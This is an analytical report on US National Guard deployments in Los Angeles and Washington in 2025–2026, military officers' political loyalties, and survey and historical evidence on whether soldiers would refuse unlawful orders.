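Breyer's count stops on 7 June, so it covers what the president could have known when he signed the order and leaves out later disorder. Even so, the government's argument is much stronger for the first weekend and for Camarillo than for most of what the Guard did. Violence in Compton in early June does not explain why 300 soldiers stood outside a quiet farm in the desert, or why soldiers closed a road in Carpinteria to save agents time.

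### Dismissals and the speech at Quantico

The officers who received these orders had recently seen colleagues lose their jobs. In February 2025, four months before the Los Angeles deployment, Trump dismissed General Charles Q. Brown as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and Hegseth began replacing the services' senior judge advocates. Hegseth said he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. More dismissals followed.

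Presidents may choose their own advisers, and Breyer's findings do not connect the removal of the lawyers to the advice Task Force 51 received. Different senior lawyers might have approved the same exception. The dismissals changed what an officer could expect if he objected. The effect is hard to measure because an officer who decides to keep quiet leaves no record of it.

On 30 September 2025 Hegseth gathered hundreds of generals and admirals at the Marine base in Quantico, Virginia. He said that officers who disliked his plans for the armed forces should resign. Trump then spoke of a "war from within" and suggested using dangerous American cities as "training grounds" for the military. The officers listened mostly in silence, which is the usual and correct behaviour when a president gives a political speech, so their silence is not evidence of how many agreed.

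The president's speech at Quantico was not an order, so nobody there had anything to refuse. The phrase "training grounds" still affects how a commander understands later orders. Soldiers train to fight an enemy, and the Guard members in Detroit in 1967 fired so much partly because they imagined they were facing one.

### Quick-reaction forces

The administration was also working to speed up deployments. In an executive order of 25 August 2025, Trump told the Pentagon to prepare a standing National Guard force that could go anywhere in the country to deal with civil disturbances. In October, the Guard's national headquarters planned to have about 23,500 members, 500 in most states, trained and ready by the start of 2026.

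There is a good argument for training the new units, because Guard members went into Detroit in 1967 and Los Angeles in 1992 with too little riot training. The units also stay under their governors until the president federalises them or the governors agree to lend them. The risk is that a force able to leave within hours gives a governor, a judge or a military lawyer even less time to object before it arrives than they had in Los Angeles in 2025. The first soldiers arrived there two days after the first protests, and the lawsuit came a day later.

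In October 2026 Hegseth let the U.S. Marshals Service use a D.C. National Guard brigade that had served as a quick-reaction force to help protect senior federal officials and important federal buildings. The Associated Press obtained memos on the decision, Boston 25 News' *Hegseth allows National Guard to boost DC patrols with military vehicles* reported.

### Washington's longer deployment

Those memos, signed on 29 October, also expanded the ordinary patrols. Hegseth approved 60 marked patrol cars, tactical vehicles, two boats and portable light towers. Soldiers supporting operations against gangs and drug dealers may now carry rifles as well as pistols. But he required troops to wear uniform and barred them from taking part in high-speed chases or carrying rifles in Metro stations. A later memo turned down a request for Guard helicopters.

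Much of the Guard's work in Washington has been mundane, such as walking through neighbourhoods, clearing homeless camps and helping to clean up the city. There have also been failures of discipline. Police arrested a Georgia soldier for pulling a gun on another Guard member and a second soldier for carrying an unauthorised weapon. These incidents involve a few people out of thousands, but a longer mission with more rifles creates more opportunities for such incidents.

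Hegseth has credited the Guard with a "staggering" fall in crime, but the police figures are more mixed. From January to early November 2026, homicides were 26% lower and total crime was 11% lower than in the same months of 2025, but violent crime was 12% higher and assaults with a dangerous weapon were 39% higher (Frudd, 2026, *Hegseth Authorizes National Guard To Use Military Vehicles, Boats, Patrol Cars*). The comparison can't isolate the Guard's effect because its soldiers were already in the city for the last part of the 2025 period.

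### The November 2026 elections

Before the midterm elections, a National Guard spokesperson said the armed forces had no plans to send federal troops, or Guard members under federal command, to polling places. myportal.gr's *Εκλογές στις ΗΠΑ*, a Greek report based on CNN's coverage, listed five states where governors were using their own Guard for the election. In Arizona, Colorado, Iowa and Illinois, Guard members were monitoring computer networks or standing by to help respond to cyberattacks. Washington State had unarmed Guard members out of uniform available to watch ballot drop boxes, after an arson attack on ballots in 2024.

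The Guard members who stood beside drop boxes in the District of Columbia, by contrast, were part of the crime mission. Voters could find them intimidating even if nobody had ordered them to intimidate anyone. A soldier told to stand there would have had no obvious reason to think the order was unlawful.

### Congress and the defense secretary

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. A week later the outgoing House, still under Republican control, took up articles of impeachment against Hegseth. Their sponsor was Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who had lost his primary to a candidate Hegseth campaigned for. The House voted 211 to 204 to refer the articles to the Judiciary Committee, which ended the effort for the time being (Kime, *House Republicans sidestep effort to impeach Hegseth*, 2026). Massie was the only Republican to vote against the referral, and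 eleven Democrats did not vote (The Dispute Index, *Pete Hegseth impeachment proposals*, 2026).

Hawaii Public Radio's *Thomas Massie files articles of impeachment against Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth* (2026) listed eight charges. Most concerned military action in Iran, Yemen and Venezuela, one concerned the boat strikes, and one concerned the attempt to punish Senator Mark Kelly over the lawmakers' video. None was about soldiers in American cities. An earlier set of articles, filed by a Democrat in April, had accused Hegseth of politicising the armed forces. Removing him would take a two-thirds vote in the Senate. IBTimes UK's *Could Pete Hegseth Be Impeached Next?* reported that Adam Smith, who is likely to chair the House Armed Services Committee, has promised closer oversight of the Pentagon, including of the firing of senior officers. Hearings could reveal what those officers had advised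 about domestic deployments.

### What the troops' compliance shows

Task Force 51 carried out a deployment that judges later found unlawful on two grounds. This does not show that its soldiers would obey any order, because most of them stood outside buildings, rode behind federal agents or closed roads, and nobody ordered them to shoot. A Guard member who refused to go that summer would have risked a conviction by relying on a legal argument that three appeals judges had just rejected.

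The deployments are better evidence about orders whose legality is disputed. Commanders will probably carry out such orders, and their troops will go along, when the violence is limited and the department's lawyers have approved the mission. That happened in Los Angeles even though the commander had legal doubts. On 7 June, officers on his staff correctly understood that police work was forbidden, but they soon accepted an oral exception to the rule.

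The mission also grew in small steps. The first soldiers arrived on 8 June and guarded a federal detention centre, which was probably lawful. Soldiers from the same task force then closed a road in Long Beach, and on 18 June some surrounded a farm 140 miles from the detention centre. Each new task looked much like the one before it, so a soldier waiting for an order plainly different from the last would not have received one that summer.

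## Party loyalties among officers and enlisted personnel

A Guard member who closed a road for immigration agents in 2025 may have done so because lawyers had approved it, because soldiers usually follow orders, or because he had voted for President Trump and liked the mission. If the last reason is common, soldiers may be slow to notice when a president they support gives an unlawful order, and too quick to suspect orders from a president they dislike.

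Jim Golby, a specialist in civil-military relations, told Military Times (2020) that researchers had produced only a handful of good surveys on soldiers' politics. Many polls lump together officers, enlisted troops and veterans, whose politics differ.

### Officers

The political scientist Ole Holsti surveyed American leaders, including senior officers, every four years from 1976 to 1996. In 1976, soon after the Vietnam War, a third of the officers called themselves Republicans, 12% Democrats and 46% independents. By 1996, 67% were Republicans, 7% Democrats and 22% independents. The Republican share grew mainly as the independent share shrank. Holsti's military samples were small, but Peter Feaver and the historian Richard Kohn found much the same in a larger survey in 1998 and 1999, in which 64% of up-and-coming officers were Republicans and 8% were Democrats.

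The end of the draft in 1973 probably contributed, since people who disliked military life could stay out. Officers may also have moved towards the party that wanted to spend more on defense. That kind of support can fade. During the budget fights of 2013, an Army sergeant first class said people no longer felt that Republicans looked out for the military as they once had (The Washington Times, 2013).

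Heidi Urben surveyed more than 4,000 of her fellow Army officers in 2009. According to The World's *West Point professor says centrists outnumber partisans in U.S. military* (2013), about 60% identified as Republicans, but most of these were centrists without strong partisan attitudes. Her figure is lower than the earlier ones, but it covers only one service and a wider range of ranks, so it doesn't show that officers were leaving the party. No comparable public survey of officers from Trump's second term appears to exist.

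### Enlisted troops

Jason Dempsey, an Army officer, surveyed more than 1,000 soldiers in 2004. He found that officers leaned heavily Republican, but enlisted soldiers, who make up most of the Army, were politically much closer to the general public. Many enlisted soldiers did not identify strongly with either party.

In a 2016 poll of Military Times readers, 26% of officers called themselves independents, compared with 20% of enlisted troops, while enlisted troops were more likely to call themselves libertarians (Air Force Times, *Libertarians and independents are eroding the GOP's military support*, 2016). In a 2018 poll, 44% of troops viewed Trump favourably and 43% unfavourably, and officers thought significantly less of him than enlisted troops did (Air Force Times, *Troops see rising political tension in the ranks, poll shows*, 2018). Officers can therefore be more Republican than their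 soldiers and still think less of a particular Republican president. These polls rely on people who choose to respond, so the differences between ranks are more informative than the exact percentages.

### Veterans and the newest polls

The best data are on veterans. Pew Research Center's *Military veterans remain a Republican group* (2024) used a panel recruited by random sampling and found that 63% of veteran voters identified with or leaned towards the Republicans and 35% the Democrats. Another 2024 poll, conducted by Change Research and reported in Nazzaro's *Trump tops Harris among veterans* (2024), separated veterans from people still serving. Veterans for Responsible Leadership, an advocacy group, paid for that poll, according to WCBM's *‘Veterans’ Poll*. A 2026 poll described in Rasmussen Reports' *Trump Approval at 60% Among Military Voters* combined veterans with people still serving.

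| Who answered | Date | Republican | Democrat | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 876 veterans registered to vote | Aug–Sept 2024 | 61% (Trump) | 37% (Harris) | Pew Research Center |
| Veterans | Aug 2024 | 51% (Trump) | 41% (Harris) | Nazzaro |
| Active-duty, Guard and reserve members | Aug 2024 | 49% (Trump) | 44% (Harris) | Nazzaro |
| 1,516 likely voters, mostly veterans | Feb–March 2026 | 57% (Congress) | 35% (Congress) | Rasmussen Reports |

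Veterans' party loyalties are a poor guide to those of serving troops. Many veterans left the military decades ago, and their politics vary by race. Pew found that 72% of White veterans leaned Republican, compared with 11% of Black veterans. Poll results also depend on which veterans a pollster reaches. Members of Iraq and Afghanistan Veterans of America, two-thirds of whom had a university degree, were evenly split between Trump and Harris, according to Truthdig's *In 2024, Veterans Voted for Trump* (2024).

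The 2026 polls differ on Trump's approval. In Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2026), 60% of respondents approved of his performance, but only 15% of the sample was still serving and a quarter had ever been officers. In September, Change Research polled 731 troops, veterans and relatives for Common Defense, a progressive veterans' group. Among the troops and veterans, 47% approved of Trump as commander-in-chief and 50% disapproved, according to IBTimes UK's *'Readiness Crisis'*. Six months of war with Iran may explain some of the difference, and the differing samples may too. Neither poll shows how serving officers would vote.

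### The West Point list experiment

Between December 2019 and January 2020, Risa Brooks, Michael Robinson and Heidi Urben surveyed 1,470 second- and third-year cadets at West Point, the Army's academy for future officers. Of these, 57% were Republicans and 24% Democrats.

A cadet might not admit to a researcher that he would follow an order that damages democracy. A list experiment gets around this by never asking him directly. Researchers split the respondents at random into two groups and show one group a short list of harmless statements. The other group sees the same list with the sensitive statement added. Everyone reports only how many statements he agrees with, not which ones. The share who agree with the sensitive statement is then

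share = average count for the longer list − average count for the shorter list

If the averages were 1.9 and 1.6, for example, the researchers would estimate that 30% agreed with the extra statement. A cadet who answers "two" doesn't reveal whether he agrees with it, but one who agrees with every statement on the longer list does. Researchers therefore choose harmless statements for the rest of the list and avoid sets that many people would agree with entirely.

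This privacy makes the estimates less precise. If the counts have a standard deviation of about one statement, the estimate for 1,470 cadets has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points, compared with less than 3 for a direct question. For the 350 or so Democrats alone, it would be about 21 points. A list experiment of this size can therefore detect a view that many cadets share, but it can compare the parties only roughly.

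*Following Orders or Following the Oath?* (Brooks, Robinson and Urben, 2024) reported that when cadets could hide their answers, many supported following civilian orders even if these conflicted with democratic traditions. It added that partisan dynamics may have influenced the responses. An earlier version, *Huntington, Janowitz, or None of the Above?* (2020), called the evidence on cadets who put orders first "concerning". Military Times, which had obtained a draft, reported that 28% of cadets would not "resist civilian orders that threaten the country's democratic traditions".

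It isn't clear how worrying this is. Eugene Fidell, a co-founder of the Orders Project, told Military Times that the question was vague. A cadet who chose obedience could have been thinking of an unlawful order, such as one to cancel an election, or of a lawful but harmful one, such as an order to patrol an opposition city. The survey also took place entirely while Trump was president, so its results can't distinguish Republican cadets who believe in obeying any president from those who trusted Trump.

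### Selective endorsement

The researchers found what they call "selective endorsement" among cadets, who tend to support professional norms as long as these do not conflict with their party loyalties. A cadet might, for example, agree that officers should stay out of politics but see nothing wrong with a general in uniform praising the cadet's preferred candidate.

*What Makes a Military Professional?* (Brooks, Robinson and Urben, 2022), a companion article using the same survey, sorted cadets by their answers about working with civilian leaders and staying nonpartisan. Some held orthodox views in line with Huntington's theory. Others consistently rejected them, gave inconsistent answers or did not commit themselves. About a quarter had "motivated norms", the researchers' term for norms that the cadets followed when convenient and dropped when the norms clashed with their party loyalties.

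These cadets are a minority (a quarter), but their commitment to the norms would be least reliable when it matters most. If a president of their own party told soldiers to break up the other party's rallies, the norm of neutrality would conflict with their party loyalty. The officer corps would fail as a check only if many cadets overlooked the norm at the same time, which is more likely under a Republican president because more than half of those surveyed were Republicans.

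*Speaking Out* (2023) surveyed retired generals and admirals and found that they broadly agreed they should avoid partisan speech, but disagreed considerably about when the rule applies and what justifies breaking it.

### The Norwegian roommates

Soldiers' views may also change after they join. Dahlum, Hanson and colleagues, in *Is Support for Authoritarian Rule Contagious?*, tested this in Norway in 2022. They asked new recruits whether a country needs an effective strong leader, even one who sometimes ignores parliament and elections, and 22% agreed while 48% disagreed. The researchers then had them randomly assigned to rooms for eight weeks of basic training and asked again at the end.

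Recruits were assigned roommates at random, which matters because people usually choose friends who already agree with them. Recruits whose roommates had initially scored one point higher on a five-point scale of support for a strong leader ended up 0.16 points higher themselves. This is a small change from living with people whose views were far from the average. Roommates could lower a recruit's support as well as raise it, and overall support did not rise during training.

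A second experiment produced a larger change. The researchers told some recruits that only a minority had disagreed with the statement, and told others that more had disagreed than agreed. Both descriptions were true. Recruits given the first description scored 0.42 points higher than those given the second, so soldiers' opinions can depend partly on what they think other soldiers believe.

Norway's conscripts are somewhat like American volunteers, because the armed forces select them partly for motivation and most say they serve willingly. The second experiment also had similar results among Norwegian civilians and in a survey covering more than 29 countries. It is therefore plausible that American soldiers influence one another too, but the effect might be quite different in size. Young Americans come from a much more polarised country and may hold their political views more firmly. Dahlum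 and colleagues warn against applying their estimate to every social setting.

The study also did not measure obedience, and a soldier who says he would like a strong leader would not necessarily agree to arrest a legislator for one. It found no clear effect of roommates on support for the military taking over from an incompetent government, although its test of this was less precise.

### How the mix could change

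The armed forces replace enlisted troops quickly, so changes in party loyalty among young civilians can reach the ranks within a few years. The Daily Beast's *Trump Hit by Ominous Midterm Warning as Voters Flee the GOP* reports that 15% of male voters aged 18 to 44 called themselves Republicans in a May 2026 CNN poll, down from 27% in 2024. The Democrats did not gain, because most of the men who left became independents. The ranks will change less if most of the young men who still want to enlist also still support the president.

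The officer corps changes more slowly, because the services promote generals from within, and most generals have served for decades. Small differences in who stays and who gets promoted can still add up. Suppose 60 of 100 new officers are Republicans. At each of three stages, half of the Republicans stay and win promotion, but only 45% of the others do. Republicans would then make up 67% of those left, even though nobody had tried to remove the others.

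Voluntary departures can also make the force friendlier to the president if most of those who leave are his critics. In the Common Defense poll, 53% of active-duty respondents said they wanted to leave sooner because the military was becoming more political. IBTimes UK did not report these respondents' party loyalties, and many people who say they want to quit will stay.

Dismissals such as those of 2025 and 2026 can change the top ranks much faster. Data on party affiliation might not show the change, because a president who wants compliant generals can replace one Republican with another. The Siasat Daily's *Iran war gives Democrats opening in veteran-heavy US House races* reports that Lou Christensen, a retired Air Force colonel and registered Republican, told a reporter in 2026 that Congress needed to put up guardrails against Trump. An officer like him would count as a Republican in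 every survey cited here.

### From opinions to actions

Soldiers may vote as they please. Huntington's ideal of neutrality concerns how officers serve the government, not what they privately believe, and there is some evidence that officers can keep the two separate. Four in five of the West Point cadets identified with a party, but only 13% thought it acceptable for service members to discuss politics on social media. In January 2021, the Joint Chiefs publicly affirmed a Democrat's victory while the Republican president still disputed it. An experiment at the Naval War College, which tested more directly how officers respond to domestic unrest, also suggests that professional norms are strong.

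Experience may strengthen officers' professional norms. *From Citizen Soldier to Secular Saint* (2021) drew on a survey of more than 1,200 cadets and mid-career and senior officers. Fewer than a quarter thought that people who have never served should not criticise the military, but cadets were three times as likely to think so as seasoned officers, according to Northwest Military (2021). This gap could also exist because people with weaker norms leave early or because younger generations differ, and a survey that does not follow the same people over time can't rule out either explanation.

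Party loyalty probably influences soldiers least when an order is plainly unlawful, such as one to shoot unarmed marchers, and more when an order's legality is in doubt. A sergeant who supports the president and wants immigration agents to succeed will find it easy to believe a lawyer who says that closing a road counts as "protection", and he can believe it without deciding to put his party above the law.

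## Evidence on whether soldiers would refuse

A sergeant's politics may affect how easily he believes a government lawyer, but they don't determine what he would do if given an unlawful order. Four studies since 2020 have asked American troops about this more directly. The studies measure different things, which don't always match. A soldier may know that he must refuse an unlawful order and still expect to obey one, and an officer may dislike a lawful deployment and carry it out anyway. All four studies rely on answers about hypothetical orders, because researchers cannot test troops by ordering them to shoot civilians.

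### What troops know about the duty

The Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst polled 818 active-duty troops in the second half of June 2025, while Guard members and Marines were on duty in Los Angeles. In the poll, 9% said they would "obey any order", another 9% did not know, and 2% had no comment. UMass Amherst (2025) reported that 80% understood their duty to uphold the Constitution and humanitarian law even if ordered to violate them.

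Many respondents could also describe an unlawful order in their own words. The most common example, given by 26%, was harming civilians. About a quarter described orders that were "obviously" wrong, criminal or unconstitutional, which is close to the legal test for when a soldier can no longer use obedience to orders as a defense.

Far fewer expected to act on this knowledge. Between a third and a half said they would disobey an order to shoot or starve civilians, torture prisoners or drop a nuclear bomb on a city, according to *Majority of US Troops Surveyed Say They're Aware of Their Duty*, a TPM article by the lab's researchers. Even at the top of that range, at least 30% of the troops knew the duty but did not say they would refuse. Some may have thought a nuclear strike on a city could be lawful, since the United States carried out two in 1945, but the answers on torture are harder to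 explain.

The answers also shifted after slight prompting. When the nuclear question came first, 69% of troops said they would obey, compared with 56% of those who had already answered questions about manifestly unlawful orders. A reminder that shooting civilians violates international law raised willingness to disobey by 8 percentage points. If a questionnaire can change answers this much, the last briefing before a mission probably matters too. Trainers told the troops in Los Angeles that a constitutional exception let them control crowds.

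The troops cited international law more often than American law as their standard for judging orders. International law is an adequate standard for massacres and torture, but the main limits on soldiers at home come from the Constitution and the Posse Comitatus Act. The poll also concentrated on extreme orders, so it gives little idea of how many soldiers would refuse a less extreme one, such as an order to detain marchers in a car park. The researchers' article does not explain how they recruited the 818 respondents. Charli Carpenter, who directs the lab, wrote in a column that whether troops would actually disobey is "a murkier question," as quoted in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*.

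### Officers who dislike a lawful deployment

Most officers appear to oppose using the Army against domestic unrest even when the law allows it, as Hanson and Knuppe found in *Who Would Support Deploying the Military to Domestic Protests?* (2024). In 2022 they gave two scenarios to 137 mid-career officers at the Naval War College and about 800 registered voters. In one, supporters of a losing presidential candidate surround the Wisconsin state capitol to stop officials certifying the result. In the other, a police officer shoots someone at a protest over a statue, and a week of rioting follows.

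The researchers asked whether the president should send part of the 101st Airborne Division, with the governor's permission. Across the two scenarios, 23% of the officers said yes, compared with 67% of the public. But 64% of the officers would have given the police military-style weapons, a higher share than among the public. The officers thought restoring order was a job for the police. Scholars call this the norm of non-interference, the belief that the military should stay out of domestic political unrest even where the law permits its use.

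Hanson and Knuppe randomly varied whether the protesters were Republicans or Democrats, and the officers' answers did not differ significantly. That is reassuring after the evidence of motivated norms among West Point cadets, but with about 70 officers in each group, the study could easily have missed a 10-point gap.

Several officers wrote to the researchers, mistakenly insisting that such deployments were illegal under the Posse Comitatus Act. If officers oppose deployments only because they misunderstand the law, a government lawyer can quickly change their minds. Hanson and Knuppe think there is more to their opposition than this misunderstanding. Officers with more than 20 years' service were the least supportive, with 13% backing the deployment at the capitol compared with 28% of officers with less service. Veterans in the public sample, who had presumably heard similar instruction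 about the law, were about as supportive as other civilians. Long service may strengthen the norm against such deployments, or officers who reject the norm may leave earlier.

Only about a fifth of the students at the college took part, and about 40% of the respondents were in the Navy, which seldom patrols streets. More importantly, the survey measured what officers would support, not whether they would obey. Hanson and Knuppe suggest that officers who oppose a deployment can "deflect, distract, and delay" until the pressure passes. Senior leaders had time to do something like this in June 2020, but hardly any in June 2025.

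### What future generals say they would do

The five war colleges train officers who may become generals. Just Security's *What Do Future U.S. Generals Think About Dissent, Disobedience, and Resignation?* describes an anonymous survey of 221 officers at three of the colleges between August 2020 and May 2021. They had served about 20 years, and about three-quarters were in the Army. The officers answered as if they were senior advisers whose advice civilians had rejected, under instructions to assume that their advice was right and that every order was lawful.

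| Hypothetical lawful order or decision | Likely or very likely to resign |
|---|---|
| Use the military to support one faction during civil unrest | 55% |
| Kill the families of suspected terrorists in war zones | 52% |
| Intern citizens originally from "high-threat countries" | 43% |
| Work with foreign forces using interrogation that resembles torture | 39% |
| Start an unnecessary war with unachievable aims | 36% |

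About 35% of respondents supported "slow-rolling" an immoral order, a fifth would take steps to undermine it, and 15% were inclined to disobey and then resign publicly or wait to be fired. More than 87% agreed that a senior officer may, in some circumstances, disobey a lawful but immoral or unwise order and still be loyal to a higher good.

The same officers could use this reasoning to frustrate a president who wanted to end a war, even if it might comfort a reader worried about an election. Feaver's "right to be wrong" does not allow it. The survey also provides little evidence about unlawful orders, because its questions excluded them.

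The survey probably overstates officers' willingness to resign. Fewer than a fifth of the students replied, and saying on a questionnaire that one would resign has no consequences. Respondents were also told to assume that they were right, which removed the doubt that usually makes the decision hard. The Just Security article acknowledges that no prominent officer resigned in protest during Trump's first term, and General Milley wrote a resignation letter but did not submit it. Of the surveyed officers, 53% preferred to resign quietly, which would not warn their replacements about the order.

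### Whose signal soldiers follow

In an experiment reported in *Military Personnel, Order Following, and Anti-Democratic Leadership*, Oberfield (2026) found that some service members remained committed to following an anti-democratic president's orders, while others were open to disobeying illiberal ones. A pro-democracy message from a bipartisan Congress made service members more willing to disobey unlawful orders, but a similar message from military leaders had no effect.

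The second result is surprising because soldiers listen to military leaders throughout their careers. Perhaps they have heard officers praise the Constitution so often that they learn nothing from one more statement. A joint statement from politicians who normally oppose each other is rarer, and soldiers may take it as a sign that the objection isn't simply partisan. Both explanations are guesses, because Oberfield's experiment showed which message worked but not why.

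If Oberfield's result holds outside an experiment, memos like the one Milley sent in June 2020 influence troops less than their senders hope. Congress would have more influence, but only when the parties agree. The six lawmakers who told troops in November 2025 to disobey illegal orders were all Democrats, so their video lacked the bipartisan support that made the message effective in Oberfield's experiment. A soldier who supported the president could dismiss it as a partisan attack.

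### The rise in conscientious objectors

The clearest change in behaviour in 2026 was that more troops tried to leave as conscientious objectors. The Center on Conscience and War, a non-profit that helps them apply, normally takes on about 50 clients a year. It took on more than 80 in March alone, after the war with Iran began on 28 February, according to NPR's *There's growing disquiet in the military. The Iran war made it worse* (2026). The New Republic's *Conscientious Objectors Trying to Flee Military Skyrocket Under Trump* reported that by August the center had helped about 140 applicants since the war began.

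In Alabama Public Radio's *What does it mean when U.S. military members become conscientious objectors to war?* (2026), Mike Prysner, who runs the group, described a "1,000% increase" that April. In Mann-Shafir's *As Morale Sags, More Military Service Members Are Having a Crisis of Conscience*, he gave a count of just over 100 in May. By August he put the rate at six times normal. The April and August figures could both be accurate, because a large share of the new clients arrived in the first month.

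These figures come from one advocacy group and cover only its own clients. About 140 applicants is also a tiny share of the active-duty force, roughly one in every 9,000 of its 1.3 million members. Their seniority is still notable. The Daily Beast's *Shock Military Exodus Under Pentagon Pete Exposed* reports that applicants have usually been junior enlisted troops, but that many of the new ones had served for more than a decade and some were officers, up to the rank of major. Most callers cited the bombing of a girls' school in Iran and said they feared killing more than dying.

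Official numbers are lower and older. The War Horse, a news outlet covering the military, reported in July 2025 that the Army received 74 applications in 2005, its highest total in 25 years, and approved 39 of them. In 2024 the Army granted five and denied one.

Conscientious objection is also a poor fit for a soldier who objects to one domestic order. Applicants must show that they have come to oppose war in any form, not just a particular war or policy. When troops went to Los Angeles in June 2025, the GI Rights Hotline, which advises service members, took about 50 calls in one day, compared with 200 to 250 in a normal month. Most callers were not pacifists but did not want to point guns at Americans. Steve Woolford, a counsellor, told them he could not promise that they could refuse without consequences. By the start of July, the number of calls had almost returned to normal.

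While an application is pending, commanders must move the applicant away from duties they object to. NPR reported that several troops had avoided imminent deployment to the Middle East this way. But the process can take a year and can be expensive. Joy Metzler, an officer discharged from the Air Force in 2025, owed more than $150,000 for her education at its academy. Others avoid the process by citing a medical problem or family hardship, so some objections are never counted.

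### Beijing, Cairo and Seoul

Some foreign armies have been ordered to act against protesters at home, an order American troops have rarely faced. In May 1989, Chinese leaders decided to use the army against students occupying Tiananmen Square. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into Beijing. His superiors replaced him, and a court-martial later sentenced him to five years in prison. When the first troops tried to enter the city, huge crowds surrounded their trucks and argued with them, and the soldiers pulled back.

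The leadership then assembled a much larger force from several parts of the country. On the night of 3 June, that force shot its way into the centre of Beijing, killing at least several hundred people. Xu had refused openly and was one of the most important officers near the capital, but his refusal didn't spread far enough to keep the army he had commanded from taking a leading part.

In Egypt the army's leaders decided not to use force against protesters. Protests against President Hosni Mubarak began on 25 January 2011, and the police killed hundreds of people before the uprising ended. The army announced its decision on 31 January. Mubarak resigned eleven days later and the generals took power. It is uncertain whether they had refused an order, because the defence minister, Field Marshal Mohamed Tantawi, later denied that anyone had told the army to shoot. The generals' restraint did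 not last. In October soldiers killed Coptic Christian protesters in Cairo, some of them by driving armoured vehicles into the crowd.

South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. The head of the special forces, Kwak Jong-keun, testified that Yoon had ordered him to break down the doors and drag lawmakers out, and that he did not pass the order on. Yoon disputed this account. Some soldiers broke windows to get in, but most avoided force as staff blocked corridors and citizens filled the street outside. About two and a half hours after the declaration, all 190 lawmakers present voted to end martial law. The troops withdrew, and Yoon lifted martial law before dawn. The Constitutional Court later credited the citizens' resistance and the passive conduct of soldiers and police with making the vote possible.

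Zoltan Barany's *How Armies Respond to Revolutions and Why* (2016) compares such cases. He gives particular weight to whether the generals think the government is legitimate, how well it has treated them, how united the army is, and the size and conduct of the crowd. Ties between soldiers and protesters also matter, as they did in Pittsburgh in 1877. Beijing's leaders avoided such ties by bringing in units from elsewhere.

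Barany's factors mostly explain what generals do about a whole regime. They apply less well to the United States, where a president's order may concern one city and the next election may be two years away. American soldiers could also expect courts to keep working afterwards, which gives them more reason to fear prosecution for killing civilians but also a reason to leave the legal dispute to a judge. Famous uprisings are also an unrepresentative sample, because a quiet refusal that stops a crisis early may never be recorded.

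### Why one refusal spreads and another doesn't

Xu Qinxian and Kwak Jong-keun both declined to do what their superiors wanted, but the outcomes were opposite, partly because refusing is a coordination problem. A soldier who refuses alone goes to jail while the others carry out the order. If the whole company refuses, the mission stops, and the commander can hardly arrest everyone. Each soldier's best choice therefore depends on what he expects the others to do.

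In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of riots and strikes that fits this problem. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before he will join them. Suppose a captain orders 100 soldiers to fire on people sitting in a square. One soldier has a threshold of 0 and will refuse on his own. The next has a threshold of 1, the next 2, and so on up to 99. If F(n) is the number of soldiers with thresholds of n or less, then

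refusals at the next step = F(refusals so far)

and the process stops when the number no longer rises. The first soldier refuses, so the one with a threshold of 1 joins him. Those two satisfy the soldier with a threshold of 2, and refusal spreads until all 100 have refused.

If the soldier with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first soldier would still refuse, but nobody would be willing to be the second, and the other 99 would obey. The average threshold would rise from 49.5 to 49.51. A survey would find the two companies practically identical, although one would refuse the captain's order to shoot and almost everyone in the other would obey it. This seriously limits what can be inferred from every percentage in the four studies, even if all the respondents answered honestly.

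An outside signal can restart the process. Suppose leaders of both parties declare the order illegal, and each soldier in the stalled company then needs one fewer companion before refusing. The two soldiers who were waiting for two others now need only one, so they join the first soldier. That makes three refusals, then five, and eventually the whole company refuses, even though none of the other 99 would refuse alone even after the signal.

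In the model, the rise in conscientious objection could also make a unit less likely to refuse an order. If the soldier with a threshold of 0 leaves the original company before the order comes, the remaining thresholds run from 1 to 99 and nobody refuses. His departure could instead encourage his friends to speak up. One caller to the Center on Conscience and War said that four others in the same platoon were interested in applying for conscientious objector status.

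Soldiers who would refuse only if enough others did can be swayed only by refusals they can see. Some troops in the Human Security Lab's poll said they would ask questions, go absent without leave or become "violently ill". A soldier who fakes illness avoids the shooting, but his comrades just think he is sick. According to TPM, the criminologist Eva Whitehead studied cases of troops disobeying illegal orders and found that refusals, even indirect ones, made it easier for others to refuse, and that people who refused openly were the most effective. Commanders can try to stop refusals from spreading by separating units, punishing the first refuser quickly or cutting off news.

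Nobody has measured soldiers' thresholds, and no real company has such an even spread of them. A lieutenant's refusal also influences other soldiers more than a private's does, and a soldier at a roadblock may see only six others. The model still helps explain why a small event can have a large effect. The same model applies to lawful orders, so a unit in which refusal spreads easily could also abandon people it has a duty to protect.

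### How much rests on the individual

The evidence suggests that someone would often be the first to refuse a manifestly unlawful order. If even a third of troops mean it when they say they would refuse to shoot civilians, a squad of nine would contain three such soldiers on average. But all three may obey if each thinks they are alone. In the experiment with Norwegian recruits, opinions shifted when the researchers changed how common a view seemed.

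Individual judgment is a much weaker check when an order's legality is disputed. Soldiers then have less reason to be sure the order is unlawful, more to lose by refusing, and a lawyer telling them the mission is allowed. They will probably look to their immediate commanders and one another for guidance. Most of the restraint in these cases comes from signals that reach all of them at once, such as a clear court order or a joint statement from both parties. In the summer of 2025, the troops in Los Angeles received contradictory signals from the courts and a partisan one from Congress.

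None of the four studies tested a court ruling, so its effect on soldiers is unknown. The events in Seoul offer some evidence about the effect of a legislature's vote. South Korea's constitution required Yoon to lift martial law once a majority of the assembly demanded it, and lawmakers voted while soldiers were still in the building. An American president, by contrast, could veto a bill ending a deployment under the Insurrection Act. Oberfield's experiment suggests that a quick vote by large majorities of both parties might still influence soldiers, but only if the president needed them to carry out the order.

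## Contractors, private security firms and civilian federal agents

A president who doubts that soldiers will carry out an order may be able to use other armed people instead. Civilian federal agents can already make arrests, and federal agencies can hire private security contractors. The Posse Comitatus Act restricts only the use of the military, so the president could send federal agents into the occupied square to make arrests that he could not lawfully order soldiers to make.

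| | Soldiers in federal service | Federal agents | Armed contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oath | To the Constitution; enlisted troops also promise to obey orders within the law | The same oath as military officers | Usually none |
| Training | Basic training, then unit training; often little practice in crowd control | Varies by agency; 72 days for new immigration officers | Set by the contract and state licensing rules |
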